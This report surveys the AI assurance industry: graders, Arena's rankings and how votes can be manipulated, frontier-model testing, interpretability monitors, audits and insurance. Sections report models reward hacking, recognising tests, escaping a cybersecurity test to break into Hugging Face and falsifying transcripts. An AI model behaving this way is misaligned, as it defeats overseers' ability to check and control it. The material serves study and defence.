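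Model graders make these products affordable, but they introduce errors that the confidence interval does not include. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 4% of good letters and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. An agent that writes 85% good letters will score 84.6%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. An agent that writes 75% good letters will score 77%, so the ten-point difference shrinks to 7.6 points. Grading more letters narrows the confidence interval but does not correct these errors. If the grader is also biased toward long letters, it could rank the worse agent first. The sensible precaution is to have people grade a sample of the same letters and see how often they disagree with the model.

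### Ranking models by votes

Arena lets anyone type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A win against a strong model raises a model's score more than a win against a weak one, so two models can be compared even if voters have rarely seen them side by side. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means voters will prefer the higher-scoring model ten times out of eleven.

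The leading models are much closer than that. On 7 September, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave the top two models 1507 and 1505 points, with margins of error of five and four points. By 23 November, *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and the tenth model at 1501. A 26-point lead means voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time. Price or speed would matter more to most buyers than a gap that small.

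Arena publishes the ranking free and sells labs and other companies a service called AI Evaluations, which it announced in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis of how users judged their model, samples of the feedback so they can check the analysis, and a contractual delivery date. Labs can also test models on the site before release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which first appeared under the codename "Nano-Banana".

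Arena's customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, according to the research firm Sacra. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, up from $30 million in December. Arena called this annual recurring revenue, but its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for usage and have no subscription to renew. A lab that finishes a round of testing could spend much less the following month.

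How much of this money counts as safety spending is debatable. Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use the results to improve their models for users, according to the company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Mercor and Scale AI, which supply human judgements for training models. This suggests much of the revenue comes from budgets for making models more popular.

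Arena has since moved closer to safety. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes an alignment ranking that Arena added in October. The ranking covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Buyers of agents have reason to care about these failures, which a vote for the more pleasing answer would often miss.

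### The dispute over Arena's rankings

The best-known criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), appeared before Arena had a product to sell. It examined two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranked, and they began the study because Arena seemed to show one of those models to users less often than its rivals. They found that a few large labs had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.

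The objection is that a lab can gain points by luck. If it enters several equally good versions of a model, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will probably overstate the model's ability. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena publicly replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 to 27 points, overlapped, so the gap was only noise. That is correct, but it also supports the objection, because a lab that could choose which score to publish would have gained 15 points from noise.

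Arena estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it disappears as new votes arrive. It dismissed a simulated gain of more than 100 points as the product of an arbitrary assumption. While it lasted, an 11-point gain would have lifted the seventh model in the November ranking, at 1503, above the third, at 1513. Arena promised that if a lab had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This deals with much of the statistical problem. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by publishing every result and capping the number of versions a lab could test at once. Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more.

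Singh and colleagues also objected that the large labs received more data, estimating that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. This disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers have not released everything used to make them. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

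The data matters because a lab can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions, with answers judged by a model, so the result does not show how far a model would rise in the live ranking. But ArenaHard's questions came from Arena's users, and the experiment is good evidence that training on similar questions can more than double a model's win rate on a test.

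A ranked model may also differ from the one the public can use. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to please voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), changed its policies and added the publicly released version.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing just 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. This is a worst case, because the study deliberately removed the most influential votes, and it mainly shows that the top models were almost tied. The study also compared rankings judged by people with rankings judged by a model, and neither kind was consistently more fragile. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, held up better. A company choosing a model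 for specialised work might reasonably prefer a few expert judgements to many anonymous votes.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to study deliberate manipulation. A dishonest voter who wants to lift model A above model B can lower B's score by voting for weak models matched against it, even when A doesn't appear. With up to 10,000 added votes of this kind, some models rose 20 places. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. A cheat could also send requests in a language that suits A, or enter copies of a model that usually beats B but loses to A. All the methods together raised a model by as many as 45 places.

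Voters are not supposed to know which models they are judging, and Arena removes answers that reveal the model's name. Fleisig and colleagues identified the source of answers with more than 80% precision by running each downloadable model on an answer and calculating how likely it was to have produced that exact text. For models that only their owners can run, a simpler comparison of wording was right 40% to 50% of the time, which is better than guessing.

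The live ranking would be harder to manipulate because it has many more votes. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos put the site's total at more than 82 million. A company could still pay for thousands of false votes if a higher place brought in customers. This kind of attack needs no favour from Arena, and Arena's reply to Singh and colleagues does not address it. Some of the ranked labs are now also paying customers, although LMArena has promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest.

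### Old and leaked tests

A test stops being useful once most systems pass it. If one model gets 396 of 400 tasks right and another gets 392, the four-task gap could easily come from mistakes in the answer key. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that developers know much more about raising a score than about creating a meaningful new test for the best models. An evaluation company therefore has to keep paying experts to write harder tasks, and may not be able to sell each set for long.

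Votes avoid part of this problem, because users bring new requests every day and the scores are relative. The rankings still go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 was second in early September with 1505 points. Eleven weeks later, better models had pushed it down to eighth, although it still had 1503 points. This is good for Arena's business, because a lab has to keep testing to know how its models rank.

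A test can also lose its value if its questions and answers leak. Once they are on the internet, a developer may accidentally collect them with other training data. This may be why the guardrail models discussed earlier did so much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but then buyers cannot check whether the questions are sensible or the answers correct. Running a secret test on a model hosted by its developer also sends the questions to that developer, so the evaluation company needs an agreement that the developer will not store or train on them.

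### Testing frontier models

Companies that test frontier models mostly sell projects to a small number of labs. The lab gives the testers access to a model, often before release, and the testers report what they got the model to do. Irregular mainly tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. According to New Market Pitch, users of Gray Swan's platform include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a network of 15,000 hackers helps Gray Swan attack their models. Alice, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years collecting harmful material from the internet and now uses it to test models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, according to The Next Web's *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*.

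Alice (2026) says that it works with eight of the ten leading AI labs and has nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Some of that revenue comes from its original business, protecting online platforms from harmful content, so counting all of it would overstate the size of the evaluation market.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might, for example, try to break into a practice network, and it either succeeds or fails. Tests for misbehaviour are harder to design. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information. They then add a complication, such as a threat to shut the model down or a chance to escape oversight, and see whether it stays within its limits. CSIS emphasises that these are stress tests in staged conditions. If a model deceives somebody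 in one, the test shows that it can do so, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

A test that finds no misbehaviour is also difficult to interpret. If a model misbehaves in none of 400 staged runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, since at that rate about one set of 400 runs in twenty would find nothing. At a million runs a day, a rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 cases daily. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason, in which case more runs would not help. When Arena announced its alignment ranking, it argued that fixed tests fail once models notice them, and that the world needs a neutral party to check how models behave in real use. Arena sells that kind of check, but the argument is sound, since a staged threat of shutdown is unusual in ordinary work and a capable model may well notice it. Testers can make the scenes more realistic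 or examine records of real use, although the lab has to agree to share those records.

The small number of buyers also affects prices. Petersson is a founder of Andon Labs, which sells evaluations mainly to researchers. He writes from that experience in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that AI safety has few customers, and that they are often researchers or governments. He advises founders to charge more, because buyers expect to negotiate and often have no other supplier. Higher prices can support a small company, but a startup with a handful of customers suffers badly when one of them decides to run the tests itself.

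METR, a respected evaluator of frontier models, is a non-profit and does not need to turn its tests into a growing business. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, has chosen to be more commercial. In January 2026 it said it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose. Its new product team is starting with agent-monitoring software, which it could sell to any company that uses agents.

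## Can interpretability be sold as a product?

Companies already sell interpretability, but mainly as expert work for a few customers who have access to the internals of the models they use. These companies study the numbers a model computes while producing its output, which could reveal a problem that evaluations miss because no test has triggered it. The main example is Goodfire, a startup valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, whose investors include Anthropic. It sells monitors for models in use, tools for designing training, and scientific findings from models of biology and medicine.

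### How interpretability works

When a language model reads text, it represents each word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each successive layer. An interpretability company runs many texts through the model, records the activations, and looks for a pattern that appears with a certain concept, such as a home address or an attempt to cheat. The pattern may be the activity of a single neuron (the smallest unit of the network) or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations. The company then strengthens or suppresses the pattern to see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the company can watch for the pattern while the model runs, or try to alter the behaviour linked to it.

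A probe is a small calculation that detects a chosen concept in the activations. Suppose a model had only three activations per word, and they averaged (4, 1, 2) on home addresses and (1, 1, 3) on other text. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0, −1). To score a new word, the probe multiplies each of the word's activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The average for addresses scores 10 and the average for other text scores 0, so 5 is a reasonable threshold. A word with activations (3, 2, 2) scores 7, so the probe flags it as part of an address.

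Unlike a probe, which finds only the concept its maker chose, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose a concept in advance. This second neural network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. If the dictionary contained an "invoice" feature (2, 0, 1) and a "French" feature (0, 1, 1), the activations (4, 1, 3) would be two parts "invoice" and one part "French". Somebody still has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. The best-known feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic set it artificially high in a version of Claude, the model kept bringing up the bridge, according to an early episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

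Labels can mislead, so the company has to test a feature by changing it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both responded to "green" when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern green in the numerical colour codes that programmers use. Anthropic then took ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the one in each group that would change the answer. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, Claude gave the right feature an average rank of 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved this to 0.355. The test was small, but it suggests that a list of labelled features is worth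 little to a customer until somebody tests them.

A test sometimes also shows how to fix the model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes models consistently saying that somebody who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Amplifying that neuron corrected the answer without side effects.

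Balsam nevertheless calls such steering "cheating", because it proves what a neuron does without producing a model in which the neuron works properly by itself. Steering is also hard to control. Users of Ember, Goodfire's earlier product, found that a small push did nothing and a large one produced gibberish. Balsam says this is because many concepts lie on curves. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, so a straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle of the circle, where there is no day. Steering along the curve works much better, but requires finding the curve first.

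### Monitors for models in use

Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, uses a Goodfire monitor in a live service. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, describes how the monitor detects personal data word by word while the model runs, so that Rakuten can avoid passing it on. A guardrail that uses a separate model could do the same job, but a probe adds little cost or delay because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed.

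Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to a harder problem. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by stealing the answer key to a test. Goodfire made its probe from simple artificial coding examples, by subtracting averages as above. To interpret the probe's direction, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computers built to run fast only during a speed test, and another about an image model that hid information it would need later. The direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general, not just a quirk of the coding examples.

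Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the benchmark and on which of three leading open models it tested. Its definition seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution. Goodfire also reports that the probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. A buyer would want that comparison, although Goodfire ran it on its own product.

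Such high rates make a monitor's alarms more likely to be real. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs involve cheating, about 95% of its alarms will be real. If only one run in 10,000 involves cheating, as might be true of the manufacturer's invoice agent, only about 0.2% of its alarms will be real. The same probe could therefore be valuable to a lab training a model but nearly useless to a company that only uses the model.

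Labs are also the customers most able to build their own interpretability tools. Balsam says nearly every frontier lab, except possibly OpenAI, uses guardrails based on probes. This is good evidence that the method works, but it leaves startups fewer labs to sell to.

### Tools for designing training

Goodfire also tries to predict how training will change a model before the developer pays for the training. In preference training, the developer shows a model pairs of responses and marks the better one in each pair. The data may include hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read. Goodfire first runs the data through the model and looks for active concepts that the developer didn't intend to change. It can then trace each concept to the examples responsible.

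Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data, describes a test of this method on its Olmo 3 model. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs of responses in which the higher-rated one went along with a harmful request and the other discouraged it. The method also showed that training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. No evaluation would have tested for that, because people only write tests for failures they have thought of.

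Finding the cause was easier than fixing it. Goodfire tried removing the responsible examples and, separately, changing the rewards. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the two methods were about equal in how much they helped and how much they damaged other behaviour.

In 2026 Goodfire began selling its internal research software as Silico, which uses AI agents to run experiments on a model for the user. A subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers five to ten experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each. Balsam said the company was "not currently making significant money at this price". Customers who want more help can hire Goodfire's own researchers, in deals that the interviewer put at seven figures. One $1 million contract brings in about as much as 83 subscribers pay in a year, and Goodfire has to pay for the computing power that subscribers' experiments use.

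Much of what Silico's users do has little to do with safety. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, is studying how to reduce the memory a model needs to generate text. Prime Intellect is automating the later stages of training. Another user had a training run fail when the model started giving the same first word every time, and rescued it by editing the model directly. These are good reasons to buy Silico, and they may attract more customers than safety would, but the revenue is hard to count as spending on assurance. New Market Pitch notes that there is still no simple way to sell interpretability to large companies, which may explain why Goodfire offers so many uses.

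### Findings from scientific models

A model trained on biological data may have learned something scientists don't know. Goodfire studies such models to find the patterns they rely on, then passes these to researchers as hypotheses. With the Arc Institute, it examined Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and recovered the tree of life from its activations. Biologists already knew the tree, so the result is mainly a check that the method can find real structure.

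Interpretability may be worth more to buyers when it produces new scientific findings. A reliable biomarker, for example, could be worth far more to a diagnostics company than a safer chatbot is to a retailer. Goodfire's list of its research includes a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, from January 2026, which came from a model built by Prima Mente. It also includes explanations of predictions about 4.2 million genetic variants, from April. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic.

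However, interpretability can show only that a model uses a pattern. The pattern might reflect how one hospital stored its samples, so researchers have to check it in new patients, which is slow and expensive. The payment also depends on a discovery that may not come, whereas Rakuten gets some use from its monitor every day. A partner that pays for a biomarker is buying medical research, but a market estimate that includes all of Goodfire's revenue will count it as AI assurance. Explaining a genetic prediction is closer to assurance, because a doctor may need the explanation to decide whether to trust the model.

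### Access to a model's internals

Most companies rent closed models from a frontier lab. They only send and receive text, so they cannot record the model's activations or run a probe on them. This limits Goodfire's customers to the labs themselves, companies that run open models, and companies that train their own. Open models are now good enough that the companies running them are a worthwhile market. Balsam says that Goodfire has repeated its training research on Kimi K3, one of the largest open models.

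Predicting the effects of training requires more than the finished model. For its work on Olmo, Goodfire used the preference data, earlier versions of the model and the training recipe, all of which Ai2 publishes. Many developers of open models release only the finished model, so an outside company could monitor it but could not trace a fault to the training examples that caused it. The developer has those examples, so it is the natural buyer for this kind of analysis.

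Goodfire has now gained some access to a closed lab. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names it as one of four outside assessors. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire can place researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse models during training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme as a whole appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

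Contract work at OpenAI is a success for Goodfire's business. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the two companies discussed a takeover. But the arrangement gives weaker assurance to anyone else, because OpenAI, the lab being examined, decides what Goodfire can see.

Other companies avoid the access problem. Guide Labs builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, so customers get the access along with the model. But they have to give up the model they would otherwise have chosen, which makes Guide Labs' models hard to sell if that model does the job better. Transluce, another of OpenAI's four assessors, sells Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. A company can record its agents' actions even when it rents a closed model, so Docent has many more possible users than a probe. Transluce's *Announcing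 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the lab's own alignment evaluations, which is closer to auditing than to interpretability.

### Competition from simpler methods

Even a customer with full access may not need much interpretability. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained directly on the activations at tasks such as detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, as Deng and Bissell's podcast discusses. One likely reason is that the autoencoder only approximates the activations and loses some information that the classifier could have used. The direct classifier also costs less because it doesn't require training a second network. Goodfire's reward-hacking probe is even simpler, since it is built by subtracting one average from another. Any competent engineer with access to the model and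 some good examples can do that, so Goodfire can charge only for choosing the examples, testing the probe, and providing the software to run it at scale.

The cheapest alternative to interpretability tools is reading what the model writes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that the outside investigators had to work from about 1,300 transcripts, and that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts assessed by the evaluator METR. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations, and afterwards even OpenAI's researchers could not run the model. Henry takes this as a reason to develop tools that read activations, which an agent cannot edit as easily as a transcript.

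But OpenAI also said that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. If so, ordinary monitoring could have prevented the incident, and interpretability would mainly have helped to explain it. A company should probably turn on the monitor it already has before buying interpretability tools.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, labs will have more reason to look at activations, and Goodfire's monitors will be easier to sell.

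Goodfire would still have to compete with free tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an Anthropic method that turns activations into text. One copy of the model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model seemed to have recognised a test without saying so.

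The researchers also tested the method against other approaches by having AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the misalignment. So interpretability can beat simpler methods when the investigator doesn't know what to look for, though a direct classifier may be enough when the target is clear, as with personal data. The descriptions can be wrong because the training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. Anthropic has released the training code and ready-made versions for popular open models, the models most of Goodfire's outside customers would use.

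### How much researchers can explain

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by the Goodfire researcher Cammarata, argued that most of this mixing had ordinary causes, such as design faults in older networks and poor tools for studying them. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

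Part of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". One could reasonably call that one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument with evidence that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. The researchers work with Cammarata at Goodfire, so this is not independent confirmation.

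If Cammarata is right, Goodfire's work will become cheaper. Its researchers could study each new model directly, without first training a second network to untangle it, which matters when labs release models every few weeks. Competitors could make the same saving. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in this research during the takeover talks, so it may have helped Goodfire's standing with a major customer. But being able to read a neuron doesn't mean being able to repair it. Balsam says that the field has come much further in taking models apart than in reorganising them, so for now Goodfire can more confidently promise to find a model's faults than to fix them.

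Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand all of a model's mechanisms, but now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Investigators increasingly need to know why a model misbehaved, and the team wants to catch problems that do not appear in the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

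Anthropic's priorities suggest that a startup should sell monitors and investigations of specific failures, and be wary of promising a complete account of a model. They also confirm that labs want such tools, though Anthropic has its own team to build them. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A company that buys an interpretability monitor will therefore also have to keep paying for its guardrails and logs.

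## Who sells AI governance software, audits and insurance?

Governance platforms, auditors and insurers sell ways for a company to convince others that its AI is safe to use. Monitors and tests mostly inform the company that runs them. A customer has less reason to trust the results, because the seller chose the tests and profits from a good score. Suppose the manufacturer buys its invoice agent from a software vendor. Before connecting the agent to its payment system, the manufacturer would like an outsider to check the agent and somebody to pay for the loss if the agent sends money to a thief.

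Four steps turn a finding about the agent into something the manufacturer can rely on. A standard sets out what the agent has to do, such as asking for approval before it changes bank details. An assessor then tests the agent and examines the vendor's records against the standard. If the agent passes, a certifier issues a certificate so that new customers do not have to repeat the assessment. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and how much to charge. A mistake in one step affects the later ones. If the standard is vague, for example, even a careful assessment produces a certificate that means little, and an insurer who trusts it will charge the wrong price.

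### Governance software

Credo AI and Holistic AI sell governance platforms, which help companies prepare for assessments. The customer enters its AI systems in a register, with the purpose and owner of each. The software matches each system with the laws and standards that apply to it, turns these into tasks, and stores the evidence that somebody has done them, such as test results or a manager's approval. If an auditor asks who approved an AI agent that handles invoices, the company can answer without searching through emails.

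The customer's own staff type in much of the resulting record, so it is not a certificate, and an entry confirming "human review" does not show that the reviewer read anything. Some organisations build their own system instead. *The Missing Layer*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, describes how Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, monitors its clinical tools with model graders, human sign-off and measured error rates. Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, Girish Nadkarni, thinks that using outside auditors for every use would be unworkable, but that they would be almost standard for high-risk decisions.

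### Standards and certificates

An AI certificate can cover a whole organisation or a single agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and the assignment of responsibilities, so a vendor could meet it and still sell a bad agent. AIUC-1, which the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, applies to a particular agent. Zeltser, a security executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. An outside auditor reviews the evidence every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

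The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained a certificate and insurance in February 2026. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the testing involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, followed in March. Its agents were tested on more than 2,000 risk scenarios, and Schellman did the audit, according to Tarre (2026), in *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents*. These totals are less informative if many of the scenarios are variations on one attack.

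AIUC's standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and with which tools. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the certificate covers the agent, model version and data flows they will use. They should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The vendor can pass some of the controls on safety and social effects with documents alone.

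Older certification companies are entering the field too. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and data to verify that the system performs as intended. BSI measures bias using the methods in ISO/IEC 24027, an international standard. As of September 2025, certification against that standard had been suggested but was not yet available.

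In *Shaping the future of AI assurance*, DNV argues for assessing the whole system around a model. Its example is a robotaxi, which can fail because of unclear responsibilities or unexpected interactions with people, as well as a fault in the model. DNV wants assessment to continue while the system is in use, which will cost more than a single inspection. DNV also invests in AI assurance startups, so it would have a conflict of interest if it certified one of them.

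### What an audit is worth

Suppose the invoice agent has a 2% chance each year of causing the manufacturer a $5 million loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. If an audit finds faults and fixing them cuts the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $50,000 a year. The manufacturer should then pay at most the $50,000 a year it expects to save for the audit and fixes together. If the fixes cost $20,000 a year, the audit is worth at most $30,000. If the audit has only a 50% chance of finding these faults, it is worth at most $15,000 before it begins.

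The manufacturer might reasonably pay more if a $5 million loss would bankrupt it. A vendor can justify a much more expensive audit than any one of its customers can. If it has 20 customers in the manufacturer's position, the same fixes would save them a total of $1 million a year, and the certificate may help the vendor win its next contract.

Insurance changes who receives the saving. A premium that covered only the expected loss would fall from $100,000 to $50,000 after the fixes, though real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer offers no discount, it keeps the $50,000, and the manufacturer has little financial reason to buy the audit. AIUC ties the price and availability of its insurance to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune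 (2025) that insurers can often make customers take certain steps to get certified. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers benefit directly from any fall in risk after they sell a policy, which gives them a reason to require such steps.

### Insurance on sale

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes several new policies. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover. Its policy for ElevenLabs covers what ElevenLabs's agents do when customers use them, such as giving somebody incorrect information. Armilla offers up to $25 million for AI that performs badly, invents answers or breaks regulations. It designs and sells the policies, and the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital back them through the Lloyd's market in London. Armilla also sells warranties that vendors can attach to their products. Both limits are per customer, so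 they do not measure how much insurance either company has sold.

The event that triggers a payment matters as much as the policy's limit. The reinsurer Munich Re, which has sold AI insurance since 2018, agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system falls short. It has insured a mortgage-screening tool this way, after evaluating the tool. A measured error rate gives the insurer and customer less to dispute, but an invoice agent could be 99% accurate and still send one very large payment to a thief. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, instead covers lawsuits over generative AI.

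Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will start selling a policy for smaller American businesses on 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it covers incidents in which an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval. It can pay for money the customer fails to recover, the cost of an agent stuck in a loop, and claims from other people. This policy fits the manufacturer's problem better, but the manufacturer will need a written scope and a log of the agent's actions to show that the agent exceeded its scope.

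Most existing business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it, but that may soon change. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer would lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentioned AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

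A company without insurance can recover little from its model supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most of OpenAI's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A manufacturer that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $5 million would therefore have to cover the other $4.94 million from other sources.

### Why insurers do not know the 2%

Car insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of past claims. Suppose an AI insurer has covered only 100 similar companies for a year, and two of them each had a $5 million loss. Its best estimate of the annual chance of such a loss is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 7%. The annual premium needed to cover expected losses could then be from $12,000 to $350,000 per company.

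It is even harder for an insurer to price the effect of an audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that audits cut the risk from 2% to 1%, the insurer would need to follow about 2,300 audited and 2,300 unaudited companies for a year. By then many of them would be using a different model. AIUC-1 testing gives pass and fail rates for each type of risk, as ElevenLabs explains, but these are not loss rates. An agent that fails 1% of simulated attacks might never cause a loss if nobody attacks it, or might cause a large one if it handles large payments.

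The size of a loss is uncertain too. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's mistake with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because an insurer can price a chatbot's mistakes separately from a developer's copyright disputes, and losses within one type of use should vary less.

Customers also know more than the insurer about how they use AI. A company that lets its AI agent pay anyone will be keener to buy insurance than one that checks every payment, so an insurer that charges both the same price will attract the riskier customers. Once insured, a company may also become less careful. Insurers have long faced both problems and normally respond by inspecting what they insure. But in a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market, respondents said it was often unclear whether a customer used AI at all.

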